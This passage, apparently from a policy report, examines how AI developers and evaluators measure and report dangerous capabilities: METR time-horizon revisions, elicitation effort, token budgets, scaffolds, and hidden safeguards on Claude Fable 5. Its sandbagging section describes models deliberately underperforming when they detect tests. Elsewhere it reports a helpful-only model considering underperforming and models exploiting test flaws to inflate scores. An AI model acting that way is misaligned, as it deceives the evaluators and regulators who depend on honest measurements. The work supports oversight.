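| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change | Old interval | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
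| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

Only the new GPT-4 estimate falls outside its old interval, but estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which steepens the trend. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old method and every 131 days by the new one, or grown about 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, since METR fitted the two trends to overlapping but not identical sets. METR also thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so measure a slightly different trend.

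Because METR had changed the tasks and the software together, it also compared the old and new software on each set of tasks. With the new software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks and rose slightly, from 116 to 119 minutes, on the new ones. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small share to the software.

Of the cases here, this one links old and new results most completely, except for the earliest models. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have required substantial changes to the scaffold. For the trend since 2019, it combined their old estimates with new estimates for later models and got a doubling time of about 196 days, almost the same as before. But GPT-4's estimates fell on the new tasks, and those of its predecessors might have fallen too. METR's results page, *Task-Completion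 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still provides the old estimates and links to the data and code.

In March 2026, METR had to revise the figures again, this time without changing any tasks. It fits each model's results to a curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had wrongly penalised steep curves. For the strongest models, a curve that is too shallow falls to 50 per cent at too long a task length. Correcting this lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones.

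METR could correct the estimates from results it already had. The same is true of many changes to marking or statistics, because a developer that has kept its models' answers can mark them again under both rules. This costs far less than rerunning the models, so developers have less excuse for skipping the bridge test.

### When the threshold moves, or judgement replaces the score

A developer can also keep its test but change the threshold. In a footnote to the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for one kind of autonomy risk, in which a model with wide access to sensitive systems takes harmful actions its developer did not intend. It describes the new threshold as similar in spirit to an older one, AI R&D-4, but a better match for the risk. It also believes the new threshold "would include several past models".

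Here the revision seems to have brought more models within the threshold, a change that a developer trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to make. But Anthropic does not name the models in the footnote or show how each would be classified under both definitions.

A change in the other direction could be much harder to spot. Suppose the invented developer from earlier raises its threshold from 50 per cent to 60, and its next model scores 55 per cent after the safety margin. Both model reports will read "below threshold", though the new model has crossed the old line. Applying both thresholds to the new model would reveal this without any further testing. (Bank supervisors ask for similar before-and-after comparisons when a bank changes some of its risk models.)

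Test scores have become harder to turn into judgments about risk. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks, and if a model failed them, Anthropic could conclude that it was unable to greatly speed up AI research. Mythos 5 beat the highest human thresholds on all but one of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer bases its decision on the scores, though it still reports them.

The biggest factor in that decision is now the experience of Anthropic's own staff, who used Mythos 5 in their daily work and judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also looks at an index that combines many benchmarks, and at internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research. It withholds most of the internal measures for competitive reasons.

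There is a sensible case for this, since a test that a model passes cannot show that the model lacks the ability, and people who work with a model for weeks may notice failures that a short task would miss. Anthropic supports the judgement with examples from 886 everyday uses, including 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. But it gives no matching count for Mythos Preview, the older model, so a reader can't see whether such failures are becoming rarer. Anthropic could classify the older model's records in the same way, which would allow at least a partial comparison to check the staff's impressions against.

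When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it found serious problems with an earlier version of this kind of evidence, a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

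Outside testing did not fully replace the lost measurement for Mythos 5 either. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, which supports Anthropic's conclusion, but it wanted more time, tests and information to answer confidently.

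Anthropic would have learned most by surveying its staff while the old tasks could still rule the ability out. If staff had said a model was close to replacing them when it clearly failed the tasks, or had seen no difference between two models with very different scores, there would be reason to distrust their judgement now. Answers that matched the task results would be weaker evidence for trusting it, since people who correctly judged a weak model might still misjudge a strong one.

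### Whether saturation excuses a change

Developers often change a test because it has saturated, meaning that the best models do so well on it that their scores no longer differ meaningfully. OpenAI gives this reason for introducing harder tests of whether its models produce forbidden content. If regulators required the old tests forever, the scores would be perfectly comparable but would contain almost no useful information.

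A test close to saturation can also give erratic results. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, near the upper end of its tasks. When it recalculated the figure as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50 per cent success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to just over 7 hours.

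Developers are right to replace saturated tests, but they should still run a bridge test, which requires testing only one model with both the old method and the new. The developer already has the old model's score on the old test and will run the new model on the new test anyway, so the most useful extra step is to run the old model on the new test. Running the new model on the old test as well would show whether the change in method affects both models equally, though if the old test is saturated, it may only confirm that both do well.

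OpenAI took that step when it introduced a simulated computer network for o3 to attack. It also ran GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini on the main scenario, which imitated a small online shop. No model completed the attack unaided or with hints, so those results did not separate o3 from the older models. Differences emerged only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution. o3 then succeeded fairly often, while the older models struggled. A replacement test can be too hard to separate two models, just as the old one was too easy, and a developer may need an easier variant to compare them.

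Anthropic avoided the problem in one of its biological tests, in which models design RNA sequences. It added two scores that better distinguish recent models, but continued to apply its thresholds to the original scores, which it could still compare with those of 57 human participants.

Sometimes an old model can't be retested because it is no longer available, which was one reason METR left some models out of its revision. This is less of an excuse for developers, who control their own models. Anthropic's rerun of the training test included models as old as Claude Opus 4, released more than a year earlier.

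A bridge test can still mislead if the new software suits the new model better. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the original tasks with its old software than with the replacement. If a developer reruns an old model with tools built for its successor, the old model's score may be too low, making progress between the two look faster than it was. For a fair comparison, testers have to work as hard to get the best performance from the old model as from the new one.

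## How hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities

Two honest teams can test the same model on the same 40 networks and report very different scores because one team put more work into elicitation, or drawing out what the model can do. A developer can also easily keep a model below its threshold by putting little effort into elicitation, though the usual reasons for low effort are probably computing costs or a wish to repeat last year's test exactly.

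### The parts of elicitation

Testers usually start with the prompt. They can reword the instructions, or tell the model to plan first and split the job into steps. A badly chosen instruction can lower a score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that one benchmark's instruction not to guess made some models withhold correct answers they had found.

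Tools, such as a command line or a web browser, let the model act instead of only describing what it would do. A good scaffold also helps it recover from a failed command. On long tasks, the scaffold may need compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary so the model doesn't run out of room in its context window. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction.

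The token budget limits how much text the model can read and write during an attempt. When the budget runs out, the testers record a failure, even if the model was one command away from success. The testers can also give the model more attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works.

Testers can also change the model itself. They can fine-tune it (train it a little more on examples of the task) or use a helpful-only version, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. If they test the ordinary version, OpenAI recommends reporting how many results were affected by refusals.

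According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, techniques like these can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an extreme example from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. With its first scaffold, the model exploited 5 per cent of the memory flaws in a security test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The model had not changed, so the 5 per cent score reflected the first scaffold as much as the model's abilities.

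### What repeated attempts do to a score

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of completing a task on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 95 per cent chance in 59.

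Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. If a model learns from its earlier failures, it may do better than the formula predicts. If a misunderstanding that it repeats in every attempt matters more than random variation in its first few steps, its real chance of success on that task may be close to zero, and trying again won't help.

Differences in difficulty also matter when testers apply the formula to an average. Suppose a model averages 5 per cent per attempt across a set of tasks. If every task is equally hard, it will solve about 40 per cent of them in ten attempts. If it has a 10 per cent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, it will solve about 33 per cent. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its score will stay at 5 per cent however often it tries. With independent attempts, unequal difficulty can only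 lower the result, because extra attempts don't help on tasks that the model always solves or never can.

The invented developer's model broke into 12 of 40 networks, or 30 per cent, with five attempts at each. If the networks were equally hard, the model had about a 7 per cent chance per attempt. Ten attempts at each would then raise its expected score to 51 per cent, just over the threshold of 50, and twenty would raise it to 76 per cent. But if the model can break into only the same 12 networks, more attempts will leave its score at 30 per cent.

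The developer's records would help distinguish these cases. If the networks were equally hard, the model would have succeeded only once in five attempts against about ten of the 12. In the opposite case, it would have succeeded every time against all 12. A table of successes per network would add a few lines to the model report and give a regulator far more information than the total.

### How much a larger token budget adds

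AISI and the security firm Irregular tested whether the usual token limits were too low for hacking tasks, and published their results in March 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about five and a half points per doubling. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens would report that this model was far below many plausible thresholds.

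A fixed token budget also distorts comparisons between models. Tasks that take a skilled person longer require more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A tight limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones newer models have just become able to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. This length rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in this length over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

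The 14-hour figure is rough, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI kept the smaller 2.5-million limit for its published trend so that results stayed comparable, and that without it models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI stated the limit, so readers could allow for it.

Hacking may be unusually responsive to extra computing, since a model can check whether an attack has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at other fields. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same basic scaffold and far more tokens than most testers allow. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without. The models could also submit new answers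 after their first. These are the average gains, in percentage points except where marked:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from submitting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
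| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap because submitting again uses tokens, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the software tests are small partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already generous. AISI found that raising the budget on those tests from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

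On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. A modest budget might therefore be enough to test a model on medical questions, but the same budget could badly understate its skill at hacking. Kapoor and colleagues found that having a model reason more before answering also had uneven effects. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left the score unchanged or lowered it.

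McFadyen and colleagues also show when repeated attempts are a fair measure of danger. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit raised scores by 25 points if they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 if they didn't. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Scoring the best of several attempts suits the threat of a network attack, where the attacker can see which attempt worked, but a novice with ten conflicting answers about a virus may have no way to choose between them.

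### How much the scaffold matters

CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a corrected version with 39 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, but 51 per cent at the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark.

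Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent in CORE-Agent and 92 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Testing both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent would put Opus 4.6 far ahead, while testing each in its maker's scaffold would put GPT-5.4 ahead by a single task. A scaffold may suit one model much better than another, so using the same one for every model does not guarantee a fair test.

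Other results point to smaller effects. METR (2026) found that the developers' products, Claude Code and Codex, did not give Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's standard scaffolds did. Those scaffolds are fairly simple, so testers don't necessarily need an elaborate one, but they do need to check that theirs works with the model. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, a fault in the scaffold or test environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, hindered the model in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks.

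Adding more tasks won't solve the problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to measure how reliably the benchmarks rank models. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between the things compared. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a model together with its scaffold), but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone.

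With an unlimited number of tasks from one benchmark, the highest reliability a ranking of models could reach is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance from some models working better with some scaffolds, and *n*_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, testing with one scaffold limits reliability to 0.5, no matter how many tasks the testers add. Using three scaffolds raises the limit to 0.75. In the data that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.1.

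A developer that tests its model in one good scaffold can therefore say quite a lot about the model in that scaffold, but much less about whether the model is more dangerous than a rival's or what will happen when customers put it into their own software.

### What the EU Code requires and what developers report

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation. They must use techniques that minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them during the test. The appendix gives examples of what testers might adjust, including computing budget, scaffold, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

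It also sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. They must also match the way the developer expects customers to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools. If the developer plans to sell a model inside a coding product that can run for hours, a test that stops it after ten minutes doesn't meet the second minimum.

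It is harder to judge whether testers have matched the efforts of misusers. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A lone criminal might spend a few hundred dollars and use public software, while a state could assign a team for a year. Because the developer chooses the scenarios, it has considerable influence over how much effort the appendix requires. The appendix doesn't set a number of attempts or tokens, which is sensible because any number would quickly become outdated, but this leaves a regulator with nothing simple to check.

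The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported against this appendix. It found some detail from three of them:

- **Anthropic**, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported helpful-only versions in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, best-of-five results on long virology tasks, and flexible token limits in hacking tests.
- **OpenAI**, for GPT-5, reported best-of-twelve results on hacking challenges. It also said that it used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting where relevant, but not which tests used which.
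- **Google DeepMind**, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests and gave time limits for its tests of AI research.

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned", though these companies may have made efforts that they didn't report. DeepSeek released R1, the model in the comparison, months before the Code existed. The three more open developers didn't give a full account either, and researchers who have studied model reports have yet to find a report that does.

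The number of attempts alone could make equally capable models from different developers look very different. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt would be expected to score 23 per cent on a best-of-five test, 46 per cent on a best-of-twelve and 92 per cent on a best-of-fifty.

An outside test doesn't always settle whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected abilities.

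### When the model holds back

A model may also score badly because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it detected a test and predicted that a high score would have consequences that conflicted with its goals. The result could then be misleading even if the testers had worked hard to draw out the model's abilities. Detecting a test can also change a model's behaviour without lowering its score, for instance by making it more careful than it would be with real users.

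Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. It gave the model reason to think that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the samples without that pressure. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't underperform in Apollo's test, but weaker evidence about other tests, because a model that suspects a check for sandbagging has a reason to do its best.

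Testers also can't rely on a model's written output to show whether it has recognised a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise one without writing anything about it, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this.

Larger budgets and better tools should help if testers haven't done enough, but they may do nothing for a model that is holding back. Fine-tuning is more promising, since it trains the model to perform the task well. Barnett and Thiergart think it might work for abilities that humans can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws. It can't work in the same way for an attack that no human has discovered, because testers have no examples to train the model on.

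### When testers can reasonably stop

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't put an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way of telling when elicitation is complete. They are right, but a developer deciding whether people could misuse its model needs to answer the narrower question of whether those people could get more out of the model than its own testers did.

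Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could answer this in principle, if testers are better at elicitation than attackers. Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning give testers an advantage, but testers lose it if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this condition, and they think it would be especially hard to meet against a state. They are even more pessimistic about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

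For misuse by people, a stopping rule would at least make the testers' decision less arbitrary. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the largest budget, *B*:

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here *y*(*B*) is the score at the full budget, *y*(*B*/2) is the score at half of it, and *g* is the gain to expect from ten times as many tokens if the trend continues. They describe growth as weak when *g* is below one percentage point. If the invented developer's model scored 27 per cent at half its budget and 30 per cent at the full budget, *g* would be 3 divided by 0.301, or about 10 points. The developer's safety margin was ten points, so an attacker with ten times the budget could use it up even without better tools.

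McFadyen and colleagues use the measure to describe their results, but a regulator that turned it into a rule would need to watch for false plateaus. One of AISI's simulated networks, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only completed attacks would have seen the score stay at zero and stopped too early. Counting how many of the attack's 32 steps the model completed would have shown whether it was getting closer. A poor scaffold or a sandbagging model can also keep a score low at any budget. Using more than one scaffold guards against a poor one. OpenAI already asks outside testers to run its models in Codex at least once, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down setup.

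Cost is a weak reason to stop automated hacking tests early. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600. Costs rise quickly for harder tasks, though, because work that takes a person weeks may require billions of tokens.

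The cost of each success can also show whether a low score matters. If a model breaks into a network in 5 per cent of attempts, at $10 an attempt, an attacker can expect to pay about $200 per break-in, so the low success rate is not reassuring. Failed attempts might alert the defenders, which would raise the real cost.

Testers can also overstate an ability if they adjust the prompts until the model does well on one set of tasks, because those prompts may work only on that set. The International Network therefore recommends setting aside 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks for the final score and not looking at them while adjusting the method. It also asks testers to record every change and its effect. A model may also raise its score by exploiting flaws in the tests. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting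 successes achieved this way.

Developers have a stronger reason for leaving some details out of a public report, because a terrorist could use a prompt that gets a model to design a pathogen, and a competitor could use a clever scaffold. But most of what a reader needs, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and whether testers used a helpful-only version, reveals little about how to carry out an attack. AISI and Irregular published budgets and costs for hacking tests while keeping the tasks private. Developers can give the prompts and training data to the regulator in confidence. OpenAI's list of what outside testers should report includes the budget, the scaffold and the elicitation methods, with an exception for security and confidentiality.

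A safety margin can cover some of the ability that testing still misses, if the developer bases it on evidence. The developer could retest an older model with the best tools built since its release and see how far the score moves. A ten-point margin might be ample for a test where scores have levelled off in two good scaffolds. But a margin can't make up for a scaffold that doesn't work. No reasonable margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5 per cent to 71 per cent.

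Some uncertainty would remain after all this, but the developer could at least state it. The table row might read "30 per cent, best of five attempts, 10 million tokens each, helpful-only version, still rising" instead of "30 per cent, below threshold". A regulator who saw that the score was still rising would know to ask for a longer run.

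## Results that outsiders cannot check

A regulator that received the fuller table row would still have only the developer's word for it. To check the 30 per cent, an outside laboratory would need the model the developer tested, the 40 networks and the transcripts of the attempts, and it might get none of them. Developers have good reasons for withholding some of this. The reason matters, because a remedy for one obstacle may do nothing about another:

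| Obstacle | Effect on the outside laboratory | What would make a check possible |
|---|---|---|
| The released model differs from the tested one | It gets a different score and can't tell why | Access to the tested checkpoint |
| Safeguards intervene | The model refuses, or a weaker model answers | A helpful-only version, or a record of every intervention |
| The developer withdraws the model | It can't start, or can't finish | A stored copy that the developer runs on request |
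| The tasks are private | It has to build its own, so it can replicate the result but not reproduce it | A supervised run on the developer's tasks |
| The details are hazardous | The published method is too vague to repeat | A reviewer cleared to see the details |
| The developer redacts evidence | It sees a conclusion without the support for it | A reviewer who reads the full version |

Developers keep tasks private partly to keep them out of training data. Outside testers also worry that their tasks will end up in developers' training data. When Anthropic required every user of its Claude Fable 5 model to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, the foundation didn't want to expose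 its private questions.

Sometimes outsiders cannot test a model because it has not been released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on unreleased models, and its table of contents identifies one model only as "Model 2".

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Mythos 5 for vetted partners only and Fable 5 for the public. Both had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable 5 had extra safeguards. Programs called classifiers screened each request for questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. If they flagged one in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

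Anthropic handled requests about developing frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a little extra training. The launch announcement did not mention this safeguard, but Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers were protesting about the safeguard within hours of the release.

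Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule would do least to restrain the companies most willing to break it. Anthropic aimed the safeguard at work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

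Those reasons explain why Anthropic restricted the model, but not why it hid the restriction. One plausible explanation is that attackers who can see which requests a classifier blocks can reword them until one gets through, but would learn much less from a slightly worse answer. But that would be at least as good a reason to hide the safeguards against biological weapons, which Anthropic made visible.

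The figure of 0.03 per cent is also a poor guide to the effect on outside tests, because an evaluator testing whether a model can automate AI research has to send it the kind of request the safeguard was designed to detect. The evaluator can report a visible refusal as a gap in the results, but cannot tell a wrong result caused by a hidden safeguard from any other result. Suppose a model would solve 60 per cent of a set of research tasks, and a hidden safeguard halves its success rate on 40 per cent of them. Its expected score falls to 48 per cent. Rerunning the test would give about 48 per cent again, so even a careful evaluator would conclude that the model was less capable than it is.

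Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, since Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and that everyone else should have access.

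On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. On 11 June it revised the system card, which now describes a switch to an Opus model, and listed the changes at the front. The list is useful to anyone who tested Fable 5 in its first two days, because the current description does not match the product they used.

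On 12 June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. An evaluator who had set aside a week for testing would have had three days before the shutdown, under two different sets of safeguards.

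Anthropic did not use the hidden safeguard to lower the scores in its own risk assessment, where it generally measured dangerous abilities on Mythos 5 or a helpful-only version. A company trying to deceive evaluators would also be unlikely to describe the method in its system card. But that general warning is little help to evaluators who need to know which of their own results to throw out.

### When a weaker model answers

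Visible safeguards can also distort a score, though evaluators can measure the effect. In the interface most evaluators used, Fable 5 refused flagged requests unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 answer them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests automatically. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

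Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 per cent, second on Vals AI's ranking, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It fell to 55.56 per cent, 94th place, when refusals were counted as failures.

The difference of 37.62 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so about two-fifths of the correct answers behind the higher score came from the weaker model. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it attempted was between 89 and 100 per cent. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused, 6.82 per cent of the answers were wrong. If Fable 5 gave all of those wrong answers, it attempted 62.38 per cent of the questions and got 89 per cent of them right. If Opus 4.8 gave them all, Fable 5 got every question it attempted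 right. Fable 5 therefore ranked 94th because it refused so many questions rather than because it lacked scientific knowledge.

An average over many subjects can hide refusals that are concentrated in a few. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points, from 75.14 per cent to 74.92, although Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity, the subjects that matter most in a risk assessment.

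Leaving out the affected tasks doesn't fully solve the problem either. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The lower rate may be due to Opus 4.8 being the weaker model, but the classifiers also determined which tasks went into each group, and the flagged ones could have been harder. An evaluator would have to run Opus 4.8 alone on both groups to separate the two explanations.

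*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards prevented direct measurement of Fable 5's abilities. It adds that a score without safeguards would describe a model the public can't use, while a score with them would soon be out of date, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. This is a fair warning to customers, but a regulator needs both measurements. Testers with only public access couldn't measure the model without safeguards, but METR and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested Mythos 5.

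### The model tested and the model released

A developer may also test a different model from the one it releases. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that its results come from the final version unless it states otherwise. But it used the same earlier helpful-only version for the chemist trial, its expert red teaming, its biological uplift trial and its automated tests concerning known biological weapons. It never directly compared that version with the final one.

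It is uncertain whether any error overstated or understated the danger. If further training made the final model more capable than the one the experts saw, the tests understated it. The helpful-only version also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on biology tasks. Anthropic says this affected only a small fraction of tasks and did not significantly change its conclusions.

The mismatch hardly matters for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as having the dangerous ability and protects it accordingly. It matters more for novel weapons. Anthropic relied partly on the red teaming and uplift trials when it judged that the model falls short of that threshold, and it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

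Anthropic could have used two of its existing tests to compare the final model with the helpful-only version. Its RNA design task and a test involving viral shells used in gene therapy didn't provoke refusals, so it ran both on the final model. Running them on the helpful-only version as well would have shown whether the two versions were about equally capable at that kind of work. This wouldn't prove that they were equally good at helping a chemist, but it would be better evidence than an expectation that they were, and it wouldn't require new volunteers.

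The best-known mismatch of this kind is between two scores for OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of over 25 per cent, while no other model had passed 2 per cent. The research group Epoch AI had built the test with OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 per cent.

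Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have got a higher score for o3 because it used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. The earlier version of the test had 180 problems, and the version Epoch AI used had 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public model was different from the one it had tested, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score for o3 with less computing power, which was close to Epoch AI's result.

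Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of about 15 points. Even if the two sets of problems were separate samples of equal difficulty, the scores would usually fall within about 7 points of each other. But none of this shows that OpenAI's figure was false. The other explanations are all plausible, and an outsider couldn't tell how much each contributed without the December model, the same problems and OpenAI's scaffold. Still, a buyer who took 25 per cent as the product's score would have been wrong.

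### What METR could see

A developer can let a chosen reviewer see what the public can't. METR has been such a reviewer for Anthropic several times, and its reviews show how much a reviewer can establish with this access.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

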